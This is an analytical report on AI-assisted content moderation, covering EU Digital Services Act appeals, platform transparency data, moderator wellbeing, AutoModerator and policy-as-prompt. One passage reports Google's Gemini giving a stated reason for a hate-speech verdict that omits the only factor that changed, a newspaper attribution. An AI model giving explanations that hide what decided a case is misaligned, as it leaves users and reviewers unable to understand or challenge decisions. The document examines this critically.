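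Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the business to strong support for the customer. Half also saw advice that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written it themselves, using the voters' verdicts and reasons, so that the quirks of a particular model would not affect the results.

Without advice, participants showed no significant preference for either side on the original disputes, although they leaned slightly towards businesses. Five of the changes moved them further towards businesses: rules, threats, compensation, technical language and extra length. For several of these, it mattered little which side's statement was changed. Customers who threatened to complain seemed emotional, while one participant described a business's threat as "normal or official". Participants saw a business's offer of compensation as sincere, but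 one found a customer's request for a discount unreasonable.

Li and colleagues conclude that the advice reduced four of these five biases, and the bias towards technical language was no longer statistically significant. The clearest improvement was in disputes containing a threat, where support for the customer was 12 percentage points higher with advice than without it. One participant explained that the advice had pointed out the threatening language and reminded them not to be swayed by it.

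The researchers also conclude that advice strengthened the bias towards businesses when someone cited platform rules, and created a new one when someone included a link. The statistical evidence for these harms is weak. It rests mainly on an effect being significant in one group but not the other, or more strongly significant in one than the other. When the researchers compared the groups directly, the differences for rules and links were well within what chance would produce. Only the difference for threats was significant, and with eleven such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in seven.

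The interviews make the harms more plausible than the numbers do. One participant trusted the links more "given the verification by AI", although nobody had verified them and they led nowhere. Another reasoned that if the AI had cited rules, the business's claim must be reliable. Similarly, when a moderation tool quotes the policy in its rationale, a reviewer may assume that someone has already checked whether the policy applies.

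The advice followed the voters' verdicts and was never deliberately wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often people would accept bad advice. The experiment also varied the reasons given for a verdict. Reasons against the losing side shifted participants' decisions significantly towards customers. Reasons in favour of the winning side did not, and neither did a mixture of both, which participants found too long and unfocused. This is consistent with the success of balanced arguments in the German experiment, because the mixed reasons on Dianping still came with a single verdict. Whoever writes the template for a rationale can therefore influence reviewers' decisions without changing the recommended verdicts.

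## European law on human review of appeals

European law relies on human review to correct automated moderation, but requires it only after a user complains. People often miss the software's mistakes even when their task is to check for them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It covers content that breaks either the law or a platform's own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. Most appeals are therefore about whether a platform followed its own policy.

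### What happens to a removed post

Suppose software removes a Belgian user's Instagram post because it contains a slur that the user was reclaiming. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires Meta to send the user a statement of reasons. In it, Meta must name the rule, give the facts behind the decision, explain how to challenge it, and disclose whether software found the post and whether software made the decision. Platforms have the same duty when they demote a post, stop paying its author or suspend an account, but not when they remove bulk spam.

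Platforms also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that the database's template covered most of what Article 17 requires but had no field for information about appeals, so outsiders could not use the database to check whether platforms had told users about their right to complain.

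Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to Meta, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means".

Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with that body in good faith and pay the fees if it loses, but it does not have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court.

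None of these articles requires a person to look at the post before Meta removes it. Article 17 requires platforms to disclose automated decisions but does not forbid them. If the user never complains, a person may never review the decision.

In an invented example, software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wronged users complains, and reviewers correct 90% of the mistakes they see. That restores 9,000 posts and leaves 91,000 down. Perfect reviewers would restore only another 1,000. If twice as many wronged users complained, the original reviewers would restore another 9,000. Halving the software's wrongful removals would spare 50,000 users the need to complain.

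The Act is also vague about what the human reviewer has to do. Its introductory recitals call for human review where a platform uses automation to handle complaints, but they set no minimum review time and do not require the reviewer to see the whole post. A platform could have a model draft the answer to each complaint and a reviewer approve it, which would be verification review. It is unclear whether a court would accept that as adequate supervision.

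### Two sets of reports that disagree

The Act has produced far more public data on moderation than existed before, but much of it is hard to interpret. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares two sources that should describe the same activity: the 630 million statements of reasons that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025, and the platforms' own transparency reports for the same period. Those reports were the first to follow a common EU template.

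| Platform | Statements filed | Automation according to the database | What the platform's own report shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | A similar level of automation, but many more actions |
| Facebook and Instagram | 237 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partly automated | Very high levels of full automation |
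| X | 0.2 million | Almost none | 21 million actions on its own initiative that are missing from the database |

X's figure is weak evidence of how X moderates. X files statements only about content that someone has reported as illegal, and nearly all of them concern synthetic media. X also recorded that it made almost every decision without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

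The conflict in Meta's data may come partly from how "fully automated" is defined. Removals that copy a human decision, as with the Colombian police cartoon, could count as fully or partly automated. Trujillo and colleagues could not establish the cause from the data, and they recommend clearer definitions. Nobody can currently use the database to find out whether Meta's fully automated removals are wrong more often than those that involved a reviewer. That comparison would help show whether it is safe to leave human review until the appeal.

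The Act also requires platforms to submit statements without undue delay, but X took a median of 31 days after making a decision, and TikTok took nearly 18.

### What platforms mean by accuracy

Article 15 requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) pointed out that the Act defines neither accuracy nor the posts on which to measure it. The everyday meaning of accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless when violations are rare. On the day of the Twitter audit, when 0.29% of tweets were hateful, a filter that flagged nothing would have been 99.7% accurate.

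Wei and colleagues argued that the law should be read as requiring both precision and recall, because each wrongly flagged post interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while each missed one may leave people exposed to discrimination. A single combined score does not show which of these rights a platform is protecting at the expense of the other.

Measuring recall takes a lot of work because someone has to find the violations that the software missed. A random sample of 10,000 tweets from the audited day would contain only about 29 hateful ones. Wei and colleagues proposed grouping posts by classifier score, sampling the suspicious groups more heavily and correcting for this in the calculation. This gives an unbiased estimate with far fewer posts to label.

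The new EU template asks for accuracy, precision and recall. These are some of the figures that platforms reported for late 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| YouTube, user content | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, although its software missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube's numbers can all be true at once, although they look like a misprint. In a million items with about 10,800 violations, software that caught 16 violations and wrongly flagged three other items would produce almost exactly these results. YouTube's recall for advertisements was nearly 100%, so the company may have measured advertisements and its other content in different ways.

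X's near-perfect recall is also hard to interpret. A platform could get that figure by testing its software only on posts that users or other tools had already flagged, which would leave out the violations that nobody noticed. The template standardises the measures' names, but figures from different platforms are comparable only if the platforms choose and label their samples in comparable ways.

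The template also calls for results in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all of them, X covered seven and Pinterest gave none. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. The Belgian user would see a single figure for Dutch, French and German posts, which could hide a model's poor handling of slurs in one of those languages.

### How often appeals succeed

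According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%. This rate shows that the process as a whole does not automatically approve the original decisions. But the Commission did not separate automated first decisions from human ones, and 30% cannot be taken as the error rate for posts whose authors never appealed.

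Disputes that reach outside bodies end in reversal more often. These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. The fullest recent figures come from one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In the table, the number of default decisions on suspensions is estimated from the totals.

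| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Account suspension | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The centre issues a default decision in the user's favour, without reviewing the case, when the platform does not send the content. Defaults made up 72% of all decisions. Counting them as wins would give users a success rate of 88%, but a user who wins by default may still have no account, and has had no independent review of why the platform suspended it.

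Outside review works worst for account suspensions, which are among the most serious penalties a platform can impose. Meta sent Appeals Centre Europe the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content or send only the text of the user's profile. Some also argue that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeated violations, but the centre disagrees.

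The process can work when the platform cooperates. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech in 2025 and later sent the centre the post that led to the suspension. The centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the centre's decision.

The centre also reviewed more than 1,400 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hateful, and it disagreed with the platform 70% of the time. It overturned 45% of the 77 hate speech removals it could examine. Neither figure estimates how often platforms are wrong overall. Three campaigning organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, and they had reason to choose clear violations.

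Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had carried out a decision in favour of one of those three organisations. Its decisions took 65 days on average. A post about a protest or an awareness campaign may have lost most of its purpose by then, even if the platform restores it.

### An appeal with nowhere to explain

The person who wrote a post is usually the best source on why it uses a reclaimed slur. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission also took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains that the Commission objected because the appeal systems did not appear to let users give explanations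 or supporting evidence. Without these, a reviewer could comply fully with Article 20 and still have only the information that had led to the mistake.

Meta agreed to change this on 30 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users appealing a removal or demotion will be able to write in a text box and attach up to three files. The changes are legally binding, and Meta has four months to introduce them.

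The text box could matter more to the Belgian user than a second reviewer, if whoever handles the appeal has time to read what the user writes. Ströbele Romero (2026) notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements") that the agreement spares Meta a possible fine but does not solve the problem of wrongful account suspensions.

### Whether a required reviewer provides accountability

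Article 20 guarantees that a person takes part in an appeal, but that person may have had no influence over the rule, threshold or software that caused the mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person closest to a failure in an automated system may take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compared this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

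One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at taking over suddenly and the cockpit instruments were giving confusing signals.

In content moderation, too, one person may make the visible mistake while a system multiplies it. Meta said a reviewer had added the Colombian cartoon to its image bank by mistake, but the reviewer did not design the bank, which was not updated when appeals succeeded.

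The Digital Services Act makes Meta legally responsible, so regulators fine the company rather than its reviewers, and the public rarely learns the reviewers' names. Reviewers are more likely to face blame inside the company, for example if managers count a reversed decision against whoever approved the software's suggestion.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Requiring human oversight can then do harm by reassuring the public about a flawed system. A platform might similarly defend an inaccurate removal system by pointing out that every user can appeal to a person.

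Green's alternative puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. A platform could provide evidence that its oversight works by planting known mistakes among its appeals and publishing how many its reviewers corrected.

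The best reply to Green is that human review works when reviewers have enough time, the relevant evidence and the power to overturn the decision. The reviewers who granted nearly all the cartoon appeals had what they needed to judge the image, and millions of reversals a year suggest that review is more than a formality. Moreover, Green's evidence comes from government algorithms, such as those that assess defendants or benefit claims. A content reviewer can often see from a post that the software's decision was wrong, while a judge can't yet know whether a defendant will reoffend.

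The Act meets these conditions unevenly. It gives appeals real power over individual decisions, since a platform must reverse a decision when the complaint gives sufficient grounds, but it does not require the platform to correct the threshold or image bank behind the mistake. Access to evidence should improve on Facebook and Instagram once Meta adds the text box. The Act asks platforms to handle complaints promptly, which if anything encourages haste. The largest platforms must report how many moderators they have for each language and how they train them, but not how long a reviewer spends on an appeal.

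### Reasons that do not explain the decision

An accountable decision also needs an honest explanation, and language models complicate this. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) starts from a distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, settles in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the judgement to whoever enforces it. Rules are more predictable, but standards work better in situations that the drafters did not foresee.

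Keydar and colleagues argue that Facebook's hate speech policy became steadily more rule-like, at least until 2025, while its enforcement became less so. A language model can take account of sarcasm, coded language or a reclaimed slur that no rule mentions, so it behaves more like someone applying a standard. It does this by combining an enormous number of patterns learned in training, each of which works a little like a rule, rather than by weighing competing values as a judge would. Keydar and colleagues call this "rules by the millions", though nobody wrote these rules and users cannot look them up.

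They illustrated the idea by giving Google's Gemini a short definition of hate speech and an antisemitic claim about Jewish ownership of American television and advertising. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech when it had no source, but not when the sentence began by attributing it to the *New York Times*. When the source was Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, Gemini again classified it as hate speech.

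Treating the three sentences differently may be defensible, since a newspaper might be reporting a claim without endorsing it. Gemini's explanation is more troubling because it does not mention the newspaper, the only thing that had changed. Its stated reason was that the newspaper version made a claim about media ownership without expressing hatred, which is equally true of the wording in the other two.

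A platform could put an explanation like that in a statement of reasons. It would be clear and specific, as Article 17 requires, but the user would not learn what had decided the case and would have little chance of challenging the decision. The reviewer on appeal would not learn what had decided it either.

Three example sentences and a one-line definition cannot show how Meta's own system behaves. Keydar and colleagues describe the model's sensitivity as systematic, meaning it responds to relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones, but the three examples differ only in their source. Human decisions can be just as opaque, as those on the Arabic post were. A model is easier to examine in one way, because an auditor can run it on hundreds of versions of the same post and see which changes affect the result, whereas a human reviewer would soon notice the repetition.

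Keydar and colleagues conclude that the Digital Services Act is a promising start but does not close the gap between written policies and automated enforcement. They recommend independent regulators with expertise in AI, regular mandatory audits with public results, and appeal bodies that can assess how the automated system works. An appeal body can decide whether one post broke the rules without understanding the model, but it needs that understanding, or a large sample of decisions, to find out whether the same fault has affected other people.

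### What users think of appeals

Being able to appeal a decision may not make it seem fairer to users. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made participants see automated moderation as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, but they also objected to its inconsistency, to the use of automation and to content moderation itself. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post cannot address these broader objections.

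The experiment measured only how people felt about appeals, which have other benefits too. Someone who gets a wrongly suspended account back has benefited even if they still distrust the platform. But the result suggests that a right to appeal may not be enough to make users accept automated decisions.

Users may also disagree with a professional reviewer who has applied the policy correctly. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared how OpenWeb's AI-assisted system, its professional moderators and 863 registered users judged ten real comments from the news site AOL, two each of violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). OpenWeb, which runs the comment system, supplied the first two sets of decisions and surveyed the users, who saw only the text of each comment.

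Users chose to leave comments up in 66% of their decisions. The AI system would have published seven of the ten comments at first, while the professional moderators approved five. Users agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the moderators 54%.

That does not show that the AI understood the community better. A system that published every comment would have agreed with users 66% of the time, slightly more than the AI did. The gap between the AI and the professional moderators comes almost entirely from three comments that the AI would have published and the moderators blocked. Most users preferred to leave all three up. The AI's decision was also provisional, since a moderator still checked what it published. The ranking might have changed with a different set of ten comments.

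In 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, users agreed that it was uncivil but did not think it was bad enough to remove. In another 38% they said that it was not toxic, and in 8% they appealed to free speech. Many of their disagreements with the professionals were therefore about how much incivility a site should tolerate, not about what the comment meant.

The AI and the professionals disagreed about both hate speech comments, and users were almost evenly split on one of them. Barnoy concludes that users, professionals and AI apply different thresholds and should do different jobs. On an appeal under Article 20, the reviewer applies the company's threshold. A user who thinks the threshold itself is wrong can lose even after a careful human review, and Article 20 gives them no way to get it changed.

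## What automation gives moderators and what it takes from them

Under European law, appeals go to human reviewers, and the work can damage their health. This harm is the strongest argument for automation, because it could justify using software even when it is no more accurate than a reviewer.

### What the work does to reviewers

Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa and interviewed 15 of them. Most had worked for contractors of Meta or TikTok. On CORE-10, a set of ten questions about psychological distress over the past week, 55% of respondents had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. Two-thirds saw distressing content several times a day, and more than a quarter were using drugs or medication to cope.

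| Group | People | Moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 32% |

The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators, who might have come under scrutiny at work for taking part.

At TikTok, former moderators were worse off than current ones. One former Meta moderator described flashbacks and said he kept his distance from his partner and small daughter to avoid burdening them. But the TikTok survey took place at a single point in time, so the difference may be partly because the most distressed people leave. Unemployment may also contribute, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower on the 40-point scale than those who had not.

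The respondents may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them through online groups for moderators, which people with bad experiences may be more likely to join. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. Their average score was 10.7, compared with 21.9 in the African survey. Even so, about a quarter had at least moderate distress, and those who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly.

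Exposure alone probably does not explain the 11-point gap between the two surveys. In the African data, going from rare exposure to exposure several times a day added only about five points after the researchers controlled for other factors. The rest may reflect who chose to respond, but the interviews also describe very poor working conditions. Some contractors advertised the jobs as customer service or translation. Many recruits moved to another country for the work, but their work permits expired and they never received the longer ones they had expected. One TikTok moderator who had cleared his queue kept refreshing the empty screen because managers sent warning letters to anyone whose measured activity fell too low.

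The contractors did offer counselling. One interviewee calculated that the two therapists on her shift could see at most 42 of its more than 200 workers in a day. All the interviewees doubted that the sessions were confidential, and several said that managers had learned what workers told counsellors. Most could not afford outside therapists on their low pay.

Pay can also depend on speed. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) drew on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. According to *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, workers in Colombia and Kenya had 7 to 12 seconds for each case, and bonuses could make up 70% of their income. A moderator who stops to read the rest of a conversation may therefore lose money.

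Researchers at TaskUs, a contractor that employs moderators, reported more reassuring results. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators who had access to the company's resilience training during paid hours. Their secondary traumatic stress, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering, averaged 21.1 on a scale from 10 to 50 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction with the work fell slightly.

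The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological suitability. Only 131 of the 311 people completed the third survey, and the other 180 had started with somewhat higher stress (about 21.8 against 20.2, based on the published averages), so the later figures may leave out some of the people who were struggling most. Still, the results suggest that serious deterioration in the first year is not inevitable when an employer selects people carefully, tells them what the job involves and gives them time to recover.

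Conditions could improve without automation, but some moderators want automation as well. A former Meta moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that people should not have to handle certain posts and that software should act on them directly. This is hard to dispute for an exact copy of a known abuse video, because viewing it again would harm the reviewer without improving the decision. Other moderators wanted software to sort the queue by type so that they would know whether violence or sexual content was coming. They did not expect the software to replace them entirely.

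### Fewer posts, but worse ones

Automation can reduce the total harm to reviewers while increasing the harm to each one who remains. HIIG, an internet and society research institute in Berlin, notes that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. In a hypothetical example, ten reviewers share 10,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 are disturbing. Software then takes over 7,500 ordinary posts and 500 disturbing ones, leaving 2,000 posts, of which 500 are disturbing. If the platform keeps two reviewers, each still handles 1,000 posts a day but sees 250 disturbing ones instead of 100.

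| | Posts per reviewer | Disturbing posts per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, no software | 1,000 | 100 |
| Software and ten reviewers | 200 | 50 |
| Software and five reviewers | 400 | 100 |
| Software and two reviewers | 1,000 | 250 |

In the last three rows, the software works equally well and halves the number of disturbing posts that people have to see. Each reviewer sees half as many as before if there are ten reviewers, but two and a half times as many if there are only two, with fewer ordinary posts in between. A company that automates mainly to cut staff, as Meta has been doing with its contractors, may therefore make the remaining jobs worse.

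Dismissed reviewers no longer see the material, but they may lose their income and counselling while they are still unwell. Former moderators in Africa told Abdelkadir and colleagues that other employers saw little value in their experience. If a platform uses reviewers' health to justify automation, it could use the savings to pay for their treatment after they leave.

### Softening the text before people judge it

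Software can also be designed to make disturbing material easier to review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HateBuffer* with 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had moderated an online community. Each participant moderated a fictional site by judging the same 100 Korean news comments, half of which were hate speech.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20. The first saw the original comments, with the target and the offensive words marked. For the second, a grey box hid the target, so a comment blaming women for the country's downfall no longer showed whom it blamed. The third saw the target but read milder versions of the offensive words, which GPT-4o had written and the researchers had checked. For example, "downfall" became "embarrassing moment". The fourth saw comments with both changes and could click to see the original words.

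Participants rated their positive and negative feelings before and after the task, and the balance between the two was scored from −24 to +24. The share of harmless comments deleted, shown in the table, was calculated from the published accuracy and recall, using the fact that exactly half of the comments were hateful.

| Version | Change in mood | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Minutes taken |
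|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | −10 | 79% | 62% | About 4% | 18 |
| Target hidden | −8 | 75% | 54% | About 4% | 18 |
| Words softened | −10 | 80% | 67% | About 7% | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | −11 | 79% | 71% | About 13% | 25 |

Mood got much worse in every group, and fatigue increased. The differences between the groups in mood, fatigue, accuracy and recall were small enough to be due to chance. But people who read softened words took about 40% longer, a difference too large to be due to chance, and in a job with hourly targets the extra time could itself cause stress.

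Park and colleagues point to the slightly higher recall in the last two groups, but those groups may just have been more willing to delete comments. They also seem to have deleted more harmless ones, which is why their accuracy was no better.

Participants nevertheless thought the softened words helped. Three-quarters of the third group agreed that the change had protected their wellbeing, and all three groups with altered text rated the hate speech as less severe. Some said in interviews that they felt less likely to absorb the commenters' opinions. That protection might matter over months of work, but a session of less than half an hour could not test whether it does. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on mood.

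The design is harder to use for socially sensitive decisions. Park and colleagues chose comments that made sense without the news article and checked that the offensive words were correctly marked. On a real platform, software would first have to decide which words were offensive. Replacing a reclaimed slur with a polite phrase would remove the word the reviewer needed to judge, and hiding the target of a comment would make it harder to tell whether people were talking about themselves. Moderators in Africa had a similar complaint about a tool that greyed out parts of images. One said reviewers would miss violations because they could not see the image clearly, which would lower their accuracy scores.

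The option to reveal the original partly solves this, since 85% of the group that had it found it useful for the task. Reviewers who use it still see the hateful words, but only when they choose to.

### How review loses its judgement

Protecting reviewers matters for decisions too, because the conditions that wear them down also leave them little room to think. In *Re-humanizing the platform*, Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen (2020) argued that the systems around commercial moderators push them to work like machines. Moderators have made the same comparison, as in the headline of Context's news report on their efforts to organise, *'Bosses see us as machines'*.

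Ruckenstein and Turunen proposed a "logic of care" instead. They see moderation as the continuing work of keeping a conversation in good order, with removing bad posts only one part. Suppose two regular members of a forum start insulting each other. A reviewer who sees one insult in a queue can delete it or leave it. A moderator who cares for the forum might remember that the two were friendly the week before, ask both to calm down and leave most of the argument up.

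King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) reports that moderators at Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where patients describe their healthcare, manage their reactions to distressing stories while staying engaged enough to protect vulnerable users. It calls this highly skilled work.

Careful moderation relies on discretion, which can be inconsistent or unfair. It also takes time, and Facebook could not give every post the attention that a small health site can. But once software has dealt with the easy posts, those left for people are the most likely to need care. If a platform keeps its old time limits for this smaller, harder queue, reviewers have no more time for each post, even though the average post now needs more judgement.

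Automation is also changing the role of reviewers. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, observe that people now mostly handle edge cases and appeals and increasingly label data to train models. A label can affect more posts than a single review decision does, because the model applies what it learned to many similar posts. But the labeller usually doesn't see the results, and the person whose post the model later removes has no way to question the label. Participants in a workshop for *Queering the Audits* (2026) worried that if labellers mistake queer speech for toxic speech, the models will remove it and queer users will lose places to meet.

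Workers who label harmful material to train AI are also exposed to it. Abdelkadir and colleagues recount that Kenyan workers at the contractor Sama labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to make ChatGPT safer. *Queering the Audits* cites reporting that such workers earned less than $2 an hour. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) describes moderators in Barcelona who expected to track fake news but spent years watching the worst material on social media. Its headline presents their mental health as a sacrifice made to train AI. Total exposure may still fall if a model trained on these labels spares later reviewers, but the workers who were harmed do not share in that benefit, particularly if the model then replaces them.

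### What AutoModerator saved and what it cost

Volunteer moderators, by contrast, usually choose which tools to use. On Reddit, many use AutoModerator, a program that checks new posts and comments against rules that each community's moderators write. A rule might remove a post that contains certain words or comes from a very new account, or hold it for a moderator.

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) interviewed 16 Reddit moderators about AutoModerator and worked as moderators themselves for over a year. The program saved the volunteers a lot of time, removed obvious violations at any hour, and spared them from reading much of the abuse.

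AutoModerator also made new work for moderators. It matched text without understanding it, so they had to find and reverse its mistakes and keep changing the rules as people found ways around them. Suppose a book club sets AutoModerator to remove every comment containing "idiot". It will catch many insults, but also every comment that names Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. A moderator then has to restore those comments and write an exception.

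Not everyone on the team could do that, because the rules have their own syntax and often use regular expressions, a compact code for describing patterns of text. The work tended to fall to the few moderators with the technical skill. The rest of the book club's team might agree that the novel should be an exception and still have to wait for the one person who can write that exception into the rules. Jhaver and colleagues recommended tools for auditing the program's performance and a shared collection of rules that other communities could reuse.

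### Keeping the final decision

Later studies suggest that volunteers welcome automation for repetitive tasks but want to keep the decisions that need judgement. For *Altruism as Infrastructure*, Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 current and former moderators of a Facebook group that helps Bangladeshi students apply to universities abroad. The interviews took place between June and August 2026. The group has about 226,900 members and 30 volunteers. One moderator said that checking a membership request takes 60 to 90 seconds and that more than a thousand requests can pile up. At that rate, checking a thousand would take 17 to 25 hours.

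The volunteers already used Facebook's automatic filters for membership requests and banned words, and one wanted a way to reject hundreds of fake accounts at once. For posts, another suggested only a short AI summary, so the moderator would have less to read but still make the decision.

The group bans paid promotion because volunteers cannot check every seller and want to protect students from scams. In one case, a member posted notes and videos for IELTS, an English test, in a way that looked like advertising. The moderators discussed the post in their private chat, where they worked out what the ban was for and approved the post because it would help other members.

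Earlier studies found the same preference for control. In 2023, Kuo, Hernani and Grossklags interviewed 26 moderators of Facebook groups about three automated tools. According to Taposhi and colleagues, these moderators cared most about keeping the final decision, and less about how accurate a tool was. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025), Lambert, Mok and colleagues report a similar result from research by Atreja and colleagues.

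Lambert and colleagues built their own tool for Reddit around this preference. To help moderators find good contributions to reward, it predicts how a community will receive a post and shows the prediction beside the actual response. Moderators decide what to do and don't have to accept the prediction, which was part of why it was useful to the five who tried the tool. They looked for posts where the predicted and actual responses differed, which helped them find good contributions that members had overlooked.

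Moderators' preference for control does not prove that they make better decisions. People with authority may dislike giving it up, and these studies report the views of moderators, not of the members whose posts they remove. The Bangladeshi study covers one group, and all 17 interviewees were men. Moderators' final say can also mean little if automation bias leads them to accept the system's output in most cases.

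Still, a platform has practical reasons to take the preference seriously. Volunteers can leave whenever they like, and members hold them responsible for what happens in the group. Volunteers may put up with a less accurate tool if they can correct it, because they can then explain the result to the people affected.

Generative AI has also given moderators more judgements to make. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who moderates Reddit's AskHistorians community, writes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) that her team used to assess whether an answer showed real expertise and now also has to decide whether a person wrote it. The team sometimes bans real people by mistake. Members also accuse each other of using AI, often targeting people who learned English as a second language or have disabilities, and once accused a well-known historian. A detector could give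 the team a score, but its errors would affect the same people if the model treated their writing as unusual.

### How a written rule becomes a prompt

Policy-as-prompt could handle the book club's problem without a list of words. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, contrast it with the older method of training a model on labelled posts. With a language model, the process is roughly this:

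1. Moderators or policy staff write the rule, such as "no insults aimed at other members".
2. Someone turns it into instructions for the model. These define an insult, list exceptions such as book titles, and specify the answers the model may give.
3. The team tries the instructions on posts it has already judged and changes the wording where the model gets them wrong.
4. For each new post, the system sends the model the instructions and the post, perhaps with the surrounding conversation.
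5. The model returns a decision and, if asked, a reason. The system then removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a person.
6. When the rule changes, the team edits the instructions and tests them again. Nobody has to label thousands of new examples or retrain the model.

Some models exist specifically for this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation.

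The second step is harder than it looks. A human moderator interprets a rule like "no insults" from experience, including how the group usually jokes, while a model relies on its training, which may reflect other communities. Palla and colleagues warn that changing a prompt's structure or formatting can affect the result even when the policy stays the same. They also see a risk that teams will come to prefer rules that a model can apply easily, so that the technology starts to shape the policy.

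### How prompts could disempower a community

Neumann and colleagues extend this concern to self-governing communities. They fear disempowerment, in which moderators and members lose real influence over rules and decisions without anyone formally taking it away.

They first argue that if a model keeps misreading a rule, moderators may rewrite it until the model behaves as the moderators want. The published rule may then suit the model better than the members. Or the team may keep two versions, one for members and a private one for the model, because publishing the prompt could help people evade it. Members would then be arguing about a text that isn't used to decide their cases.

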